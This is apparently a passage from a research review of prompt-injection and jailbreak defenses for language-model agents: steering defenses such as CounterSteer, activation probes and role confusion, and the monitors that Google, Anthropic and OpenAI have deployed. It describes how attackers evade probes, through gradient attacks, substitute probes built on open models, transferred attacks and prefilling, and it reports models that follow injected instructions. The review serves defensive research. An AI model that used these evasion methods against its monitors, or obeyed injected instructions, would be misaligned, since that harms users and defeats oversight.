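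The competition's prompts, which told the assistant not to follow instructions in emails, also stopped many attacks. In 73 percent of the failed attacks Russinovich examined, the undefended gpt-oss-20b quoted the injected request and declined it. When he removed the warnings in a test of 256 emails, the success rate against the undefended model rose from 7.0 to 25.4 percent. The main replay kept the warnings, so it tested CounterSteer combined with a prompt defense.

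A replay is a static test, even when the original attackers were adapting. The participants revised their emails against TaskTracker, spotlighting and the judge, on Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, but none of them revised an email after seeing it fail against CounterSteer.

Successful emails often failed even when moved between the competition's own assistants. Russinovich looked for cases where a team had sent the same email to both assistants in the same scenario with the same defense. In 307 cases the email had succeeded on one assistant, and in 44 of those (14.3 percent) it also succeeded on the other. The rate ranged from 4 of 88 under spotlighting to 14 of 36 under the judge. Teams chose which emails to resubmit, so these rates are rough.

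Transfer also seems to depend on which model an attack was written for. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks across models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini were small models even in 2024, so attacks written for them may be a poor test of stronger models.

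The emails succeeded much more often in another replay. Abdelnabi and colleagues report success rates of 58 percent on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 32 percent on a version of Llama trained with SecAlign's method, against which attacks had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on earlier benchmarks. They counted any unauthorized tool call as a success, whereas Russinovich also required the exact recipient and content. GPT-4o is also closely related to one of the original targets. A replay can therefore expose a weak defense, as it did with SecAlign, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence that a defense works.

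AutoDojo's attacker, working on different tasks, got past CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, the model on which every replayed email failed. Its starting injections were already enough for most of these successes, so a replay of different attacks could have found them too.

### People and programs as attackers

A competition measures how much effort a person needs to get past a defense, which a gradient attack cannot measure. Someone with Phi-3's weights and the right software could evade TaskTracker with almost no difficulty. People working from pass/fail signals failed an average of 159 times before evading it, and more than half of the teams in the fourth scenario never got past it on GPT-4o-mini.

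People also find attacks that automated search misses, as they did in tests by Nasr and colleagues, but these discoveries can depend on very few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across scenarios and models with minimal changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant. The broadest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the models would have looked safer if the person who found it had not entered.

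Automated attackers are better for comparing defenses because they can apply the same effort to each one. People in a competition focus on where they can score points, and they learn on one level and reuse a working email on the next. Automated attackers can also be used to isolate the effect of a single change, whereas Abdelnabi and colleagues say a separate competition for every component of their second-phase defenses was not feasible. They can also attack a new defense on the day it is released. CounterSteer has been tested against automated attackers, but Russinovich lists the lack of a live human red team among its limitations.

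## Experiments on where in the model an injection takes effect

With CounterSteer running, attackers altered a tool call's argument in 13 of 18 samples but triggered a new tool call in only 3. Experiments inside the model suggest that this is because CounterSteer edits retrieved text, while the agent seems to settle on an altered argument later, in its own reasoning. Other experiments have found directions that detect injections well but have no effect on whether the model follows them, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where a defense should intervene.

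### Directions that detect attacks without controlling them

While developing CounterSteer, Russinovich found a "prohibition" direction that cleanly separated held-out attacks. Steering along it barely changed the attack success rate, which was 0.299 with steering and 0.303 without. He concludes that the direction reflects the outcome of the model's decision but does not cause it.

For example, suppose a model follows an injection whenever the first number in its activation exceeds 2, and also copies that number into the second position. An attack that works might give (3, 3) and one that fails (1, 1). A probe on the second number separates them perfectly. But subtracting 2 from the second number turns (3, 3) into (3, 1), and the model still follows the injection because the first number is still 3.

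A failed steering test is a good reason not to build a defense on the direction tested, but it doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant. The steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer, or other directions may have the same effect, as several do for refusal.

Steering may also stop attacks simply because a large enough push in any direction disrupts the model, so Russinovich compared CounterSteer's direction with random directions of the same size. On one set of 141 samples, attacks succeeded 2.6 percent of the time with the fitted direction and 19.1 percent with a matched random one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), but with only a handful of random directions, the test could hardly have given a much lower p-value. On the data used for fitting, attack success rates under random directions ranged from 0 to 47.7 percent, so a comparison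 with just one of them could have made the fitted direction look either useless or excellent.

Reversing the edit gives better evidence, because damage alone is unlikely to make a model follow an attacker's instructions more often. Adding the fitted direction raised attack success by 11 to 22 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, by 14 points on Qwen3-30B, and from 62 to 83 percent on GLM-4.5-Air. No matched random direction raised it in any test.

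CounterSteer's effect on attacks therefore seems fairly specific to its direction. The drop in performance on ordinary work does not seem specific to it, since two random directions caused larger drops (21.8 and 27.3 points in an early run, against 14.5 for CounterSteer's direction).

### Models that register an injection and obey it

Dong and colleagues use the term *knowledge–action gap* for the difference between what a model's activations contain and what the model does. Their probe detected an injection in 634 turns. In 47.0 percent of those turns, Qwen3-8B identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action, and in another 30.9 percent it never discussed the risk. When the reasoning contained an effective defense, the attack failed 92.9 percent of the time.

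These percentages come from one small model that is fairly easy to hijack, and a model that takes no defensive action doesn't necessarily complete the attacker's task. But they show that the model can detect an injection without acting against it, a problem that AGRI's warning only partly fixes.

Probes were also worse at predicting whether an attack would succeed than at detecting one. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained to detect an injection had an AUROC of 0.959 to 0.976, compared with 0.825 to 0.891 for probes trained to predict success. This is unsurprising, because the model had not yet written the reasoning that would affect the outcome.

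A probe trained on the label "injection present" may be reading something more specific. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 possible explanations of the probe's signal, such as "a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions". They put each one to the model as a two-way question at the start of its reasoning and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Each explanation then received the score

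B = √(αγ)

where α is the strength of the rank correlation between the model's answers and the probe's scores, ignoring its sign. The other term, γ, measures how well the answers themselves predict an injection, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. An explanation with α = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.9 has γ = 0.8 and scores about 0.63.

The plain statement that a prompt-injection risk is present did not rank first on any of the eight models, and it ranked 87th on Gemma-4-31B. On the three models hardest to hijack, the best explanation was about the risk that injected instructions were influencing what the model was about to do. Dong and colleagues suggest that a signal connected to planning may be more useful to the model. This is only a hypothesis, because they studied eight models and did not test it with an intervention.

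Some internal signals do track obedience better than others. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* measured how well five methods separated successful and failed attacks from the same 1,000 clean inputs. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | What it reads | Qwen3.6-35B: successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B: successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
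| Attention Tracker | Attention to the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | Activation just before the reply | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Resemblance to a system instruction | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | Concepts the model is ready to put into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Activation of the last prompt token | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

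Attention Tracker may do best on successful attacks because a model has to draw information from the injected text to follow it. PIShield and the probe by Dong and colleagues show opposite patterns, even though both read activations near the end of the prompt and were trained without information about which attacks succeeded. The paper adapted all five methods to its own prompts, so the table is a poor guide to how well each one works as designed.

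Being closer to the model's decision doesn't make a signal safe from attackers, as Jia and colleagues showed by optimizing against Attention Tracker's score.

### Role confusion

Chat models receive text inside tags that mark its role, such as user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models recognize a role mainly by how the text sounds and much less by its tag. On this account, an injection works because the model represents it as something the user wrote.

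To measure this, they needed a probe that responds to roles but had never been trained on the style that usually goes with them. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside the tags for five roles and trained a linear probe to identify the tag from each token's activation. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. They call the probability it assigns to the user role "Userness".

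They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations on each of four models. Tool tags had surprisingly little effect on text that sounded like a user. When they moved users' messages into these tags, average Userness stayed between 76 and 88 percent, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20 percent.

Userness also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues planted one fixed command in web pages that an agent had to summarize and varied only the text around it, which sometimes claimed that the user had written the command. The attacker had no feedback. Across 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 percent in the lowest-Userness group to 70 percent in the highest. In 626 jailbreak attempts with text that argued for compliance, success rose from 9 to 90 percent as the model more strongly represented that text as its own reasoning. Rewording the same arguments so they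 no longer sounded like the model's reasoning cut success from 61 to 10 percent.

All of these experiments changed the text, so they cannot show that the direction the probe reads is what makes the model obey. In a June 2026 forum post, Mogford reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, though not their exact sizes, and then tried to change the activations directly. The tests used 16 harmful requests with imitation reasoning.

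Steering along the reasoning direction made little difference to the attacks' success rate. Mogford then tried the direction that should have been most likely to work, computed from the difference between successful and refused attacks, but it only lowered the success rate from 75 to 62 percent. The steering set-up was apparently too weak to test the theory. Replacing the activations of the imitation reasoning with those of a reworded version lowered the success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size lowered it by the same amount.

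Two other observations count somewhat against the role direction. About 95 percent of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the directions the role probes use, and the probe no longer predicted success well among texts of the same style. Mogford considers the question open.

One of the role-confusion paper's authors replied that the probe's direction measures the model's role perception rather than causes it. The paper's causal claim rests on the fixed-command experiment, which measured Userness before the model wrote anything, so obedience cannot have caused it. A hidden third factor would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about who is speaking, and influence obedience. The author argues that such a factor would be role perception or part of it.

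That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the surrounding text affects obedience only through the perceived role. A claim that the user wrote the command might also make the command more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success among texts that all claimed to come from the user.

Later steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b gave a clearer result for agent injections. The steering direction was computed from the difference in activations between a command introduced as the user's and the same command introduced as tool output. Adding this direction to the activations of the command introduced as tool output raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80 percent. Subtracting it from those of a command introduced as the user's brought success close to zero. Russinovich also found that steering along a role direction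 changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, and CounterSteer's vector for this model includes a small role component.

The same approach failed on Qwen3-30B. Steering along the role direction at a matched strength did not change attack success, but steering along the direction fitted to the model's behavior did. Userness also did not predict which attacks would succeed. This is a little surprising because Ye and colleagues had found that a version of Qwen3-30B represents user-style text as the user's, even inside tool tags.

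The evidence on gpt-oss-20b is mixed. In 96 percent of Russinovich's samples, the injected text looked more like tool output than the legitimate record beside it did, at the layers where his role probe worked. Successful attacks still had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he checked. Role confusion therefore seems to partly explain why attacks succeed on gpt-oss-20b, but a defender cannot assume that removing a role direction will protect another model.

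### Altered arguments are settled during reasoning

To find out when a model's use of an attacker's argument is determined, Russinovich trained linear probes at several points to predict whether the attack would succeed. He compared attacks within the same family of wordings, so the probes could not score well just by detecting a style.

| Where the probe read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Injected text | 0.527 |
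| End of the prompt and the tokens before the reply | 0.447–0.526 |
| The argument, as the model wrote it | 0.824–0.903 |

The probes performed close to chance until the model wrote the argument. In the successful attacks, the model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. The altered value appeared a median of about 1,300 characters into the response. By then the attacker's content was also in text the model had written, which CounterSteer does not edit.

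A nonlinear probe might have found an earlier trace. The high scores at the end are less impressive than they look, because a model's activations will reflect an attacker's value while the model is writing it. The score of 0.824 comes from the point where the model chooses the value, and the scores of 0.88 to 0.90 come from the tokens of the value itself.

Russinovich next added steering at every generated token, along the direction that separated the outcomes at the point where the model wrote the argument. He used the strongest steering that left the model able to work. Attacks succeeded on 4 of 65 samples, compared with 5 with CounterSteer alone. Because that baseline left little room for improvement, the search through 24 wordings was a more useful test. In that search, the extra steering reduced the success rate of individual attempts by about a third but still left 11 samples vulnerable.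 The signal probably appears after the model has made its choice.

CounterSteer's effectiveness depends on how an attack is worded. It reduced the success of altered-argument attacks by 65 to 79 percent when they claimed authority, but by only 34 percent when they were plain, unframed instructions. A plainly worded correction to a detail may contain little of what the steering direction removes.

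If attacks can work through text the model itself writes, preventing the model from repeating the injection should help. In a small test of attacks designed to work this way, gpt-oss-20b quoted the injected instruction in 7 of 24 runs without a defense and in none with CounterSteer. But only 3 of the 24 undefended attacks changed an argument, which is too few to show whether preventing the quotation protects the agent.

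A probe that reads the argument as the model writes it could still be useful as an alarm, since the software could hold the tool call before carrying it out. Nobody appears to have tested such an alarm against an attacker who knows about it. ROPE checks where each argument came from, so it doesn't need to find the decision inside the model.

### When the user has delegated authority

Sometimes a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Russinovich calls this *delegated authority* and treats it as outside CounterSteer's scope, because an agent that obeys an injection in this case has not mistaken the attacker for the user.

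These cases make up 36 of the 180 in his AgentDojo tests and include all of CounterSteer's failures there on gpt-oss-20b. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 80.6 percent of them, about twice the rate in the other cases. He came up with the division after looking at the failures, which could have biased the results in favor of his defense, but he classified cases only by the user's request and applied the same rule to every defense.

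The activations fit this explanation. When the user had authorized the document's instructions, the signal that CounterSteer subtracts was weak or missing. In a control test, mentioning the instructions or refusing them authority did not have the same effect, so the signal depended on whether the context granted authority. The direction generalized only when Russinovich fitted it on examples both with and without delegation.

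More steering is therefore unlikely to help here, and it could stop the agent from doing what the user asked. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's note, and someone else has added a step to it. The user's permission covers the false step as well as the real ones, so the defense needs information about who wrote each step.

The effect of claiming authority in an attack varies by model. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded more often as they claimed more authority. On Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air, moderate claims worked better than the strongest ones, and on Gemma the strongest claims produced no altered arguments in 72 attempts. A direction fitted to the attacks that work on one model may therefore miss attacks that work on another.

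### Beginning the reply for the model

A defense that checks only the prompt could also miss a harmful reply that begins harmlessly. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) tested this with *prefilling*, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. In November 2026, five months after publication, Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said the experimental results were not supported. The figures below are as the paper reported them and are not evidence about how well the defenses work.

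The main target was AlphaSteer, a jailbreak defense that tries to leave harmless prompts alone. It changes an activation h to

h′ = h + λΔPh

where P removes the directions that harmless prompts normally use, Δ turns whatever remains into a push toward refusal, and λ sets the strength. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their second number. P then turns (0, 4) into (0, 0), so nothing changes, but turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), which produces a push. A harmful prompt whose activation is close to (0, 4) would get no push either.

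Mitra reported that three types of jailbreak had a 0 percent success rate against AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while prefilling succeeded 50 percent of the time on both. Mitra proposed adding a second probe that reads the first five tokens the model generates and stops the reply if they look harmful. With this probe, prefilling reportedly succeeded in none of 40 attempts on each of seven models. But in the original paper, 30 percent of attacks chosen to lower the probe's score still succeeded on Llama, and the probe missed every adaptive attack on Mistral.

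Mitra maintains that one theoretical argument still holds. If a defense decides whether to act by comparing an activation at a single layer with a harmless reference, an attack whose activations match the reference will get past it, even if the defense checks again at every generated token. This is true almost by definition. The difficult question is whether an attacker can produce such activations and still get a harmful result. The withdrawn experiments were supposed to test this for prefilling.

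The argument applies to gated injection defenses but not to CounterSteer, which edits every tool result without using a reference. Prefilling is mostly a concern for services that let users write the start of a reply, and the sender of an email normally cannot do that.

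## Activation monitors in deployed systems

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published accounts of activation probes built for their commercial models. These accounts show how probes perform on real traffic and against determined attackers. But most of the probes are designed to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons, so the results don't show whether a probe would detect an instruction planted in an email. In all three companies' designs, a second model checks the cases the probe flags, though Google also tested its probes alone.

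### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that monitor the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Long inputs caused the most trouble, especially for probes that average their token scores, as Bosco and Srinivasan's jailbreak detector first did. If ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each in an input of 100,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the other tokens in a long enough input can still outweigh them. Google's researchers instead took a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and kept the highest result, which in this example is 5.

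Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, then tested on requests surrounded by huge amounts of code, often enough to bring the input close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The last two rows show results for language models prompted to do the same task.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
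|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

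The windows fixed the problem almost as well as training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much. Another new design, MultiMax, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of the probe's attention heads. It missed 0.4 percent of long attacks but flagged 7.76 percent of long harmless inputs, probably because at least one token in a million is likely to score high by chance.

The last column is the most relevant to adaptive attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request, and an automated judge checked that the rewritten version still drew a harmful answer. The windowed probe missed 42.46 percent of these attacks, compared with 2.41 percent of known jailbreaks.

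Google calls this test adaptive red teaming, but the attacker made only one attempt per request and never saw how the probe responded. The researchers first tried an attacker that revised its attempts over up to ten turns, knowing which had passed the monitor and which had drawn a harmful answer. Revising worked no better than repeating the first turn independently, so they dropped it. A more skillful attacker would presumably get past the probe more than 42 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

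Google also tested the probe as the first of two stages. The probe classifies inputs with clearly high or low scores, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone and sent fewer than 10 percent of inputs to Flash, although the error bars are wide.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude throughout the exchange, including while Claude writes its reply. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that a single odd token does not trigger an alarm.

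If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so the classifier can override a weak flag from the probe. The classifier can't catch an attack the probe misses, because it runs only on inputs the probe flags.

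Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month in a *shadow deployment*, which normally means a system makes decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. In a million exchanges, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals.

Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. No attack got it to answer all eight that fully.

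This is a strong result against people who could not see the probe, but weak evidence that the probe improved security. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is unsurprising. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The probe's clearest benefit is that the new system needs only about an eighth of the earlier one's computation.

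There is better evidence that a probe and a text classifier complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe's and classifier's scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

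### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced activation classifiers for two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The classifiers look for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. When one fires, the system pauses the reply while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The classifiers also help choose which conversations go to a second model, called a safety reasoner, that can block the reply, but they don't make the final decision in either role.

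OpenAI reports results only for the monitoring system as a whole, which caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases in its test set and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases. These figures do not show how much the activation classifiers contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels, the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. Ordinary attackers, who see none of this, would probably have needed longer.

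Getting past these safeguards did not always make the model less useful to the attacker, and the loss seems to depend heavily on the attack. AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities. When the safeguards were not blocking, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search left Sol's score on a cybersecurity benchmark almost unchanged (83.0 percent, against 83.6 percent without the jailbreak). With blocking on, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0 percent of tasks, and on none after OpenAI's fixes. By contrast, two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied on Anthropic's older text classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a science exam from 74.2 percent to 49 and 32.3 percent.

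OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra keeps the activation classifiers and that four private testing organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The result can't be attributed to the classifiers alone, because the model also changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

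For prompt injection, OpenAI relies on training the model against an automated attacker. On its internal test of indirect injections, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent with Sol to 99.79 percent with Astra. OpenAI does not attribute this improvement to activation classifiers. It uses those classifiers to catch misuse and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, to help monitor its models' own reasoning and tool use.

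### Attacks that nobody counts

A low flag rate on real traffic shows that a monitor rarely interrupts people, but not how many attacks it missed, since nobody labels the exchanges it didn't flag. Weapons requests are so rare that Anthropic's flag rate would be about 0.05 percent whether the system had caught nearly all of them that month or very few.

Test sets have a similar limitation. OpenAI built its set from difficult production cases, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The set omits attacks that no one at the company has noticed or imagined, so recall on it may be higher than recall on real attacks.

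Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's account of its safeguards is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. Omitting them is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how much each layer contributes. Companies do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI published AISI's jailbreaks, and Google published its probe's 42 percent miss rate.

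### Probes on unfamiliar data

A deployed probe will also receive text unlike anything in its training data, even when nobody is trying to fool it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for linear probes that detect malicious prompts, including injections. Fomin took 18 datasets, totaling about 105,000 examples, trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The usual test draws training and test examples from the same datasets.

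| Model | AUROC, usual test | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The results for individual datasets varied much more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 98.9 percent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool results, but only 71.4 percent of the emails from the LLMail-Inject competition. On Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The Llama probe also flagged 17.4 percent of ordinary Enron emails when it had not trained on them. At that rate, a mailbox that receives 200 clean messages a day would get about 35 false alarms.

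Some of this loss may come from badly placed thresholds, since the best threshold varied widely between the held-out datasets. But a deployed probe would have the same problem.

One likely cause is that the probes partly learn to recognize where a text came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the source was enough to label their texts correctly. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset from the same activations 89.1 percent of the time.

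Fomin tried removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, a method similar to concept erasure. Accuracy on left-out data fell by 1.75 percentage points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on the competition emails but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, which suggests the removed directions also carried information about attacks. None of the seven remedies he tried closed the gap.

The probes were still useful. At a false positive rate of 3.5 percent, the Llama probe caught 68.2 percent of indirect injections from datasets it had not seen, while the best practical prompt for a language-model judge caught 46.0 percent. Fomin points out that these results don't measure resistance to adaptive attackers. But they mean that near-perfect scores on familiar datasets are a poor starting point for estimating it.

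### What real attackers can see and try

Someone attacking a closed service normally has no access to the model's weights, the probe or its threshold, so they can't run the gradient attacks that evaded TaskTracker almost every time. They can still see whether a request was blocked and use that to search for attacks that get through. The sender of an injected email may learn only whether a stolen message arrives.

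The service can also limit how long an attacker can search. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that its monitors repeatedly flag. This could greatly hinder attackers like the email competition's entrants, who could try as often as they liked. It works less well against indirect injection, because the account that processes the malicious email belongs to the victim. An attacker who practices on their own account risks losing it, but can open others.

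A user who wants forbidden help from an open-weight model can run it without a probe. With prompt injection, the company that builds a mail assistant on such a model still controls the probe, and the attacker can only send the assistant emails. But the attacker can download the same model, compute its activations and train a substitute probe. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking through a substitute worked well against an image detector whose parameters were secret. White-box tests are therefore fairly realistic for open models, especially when the defense is also public, but they assume far more access than attackers of a closed service usually have.

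Companies can also reveal parts of a defense without releasing the main model. Fortune (2025) reported that some security experts warned that the way OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers could create new vulnerabilities. The safety reasoner that guards GPT-5.6 is similar to those classifiers, so outsiders can study a model like it, but the activation classifiers remain hidden.

### Attacks that carry over

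An attacker without access to the target can develop an attack on another model and hope it transfers. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, replayed 1,810 injections from its competitions earlier in 2026 against OpenAI's newer models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The injections were a selected set that nobody revised for Astra, and the test did not isolate the effect of any activation monitor.

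There is less evidence on whether attacks transfer between probes. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so text that evades one classifier may not evade another, but OpenAI does not report testing this. Russinovich's attacks on a rebuilt copy of CounterSteer's vector can't show whether attacks transfer either, because they failed against both the copy and the original.

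If a company monitors a closed agent by running a probe on a small open model, an attacker may be able to hijack the agent while evading the probe. A few teams did this against TaskTracker in the email competition. The attacker could download the small model and practice evading a similar probe before sending anything to the agent.
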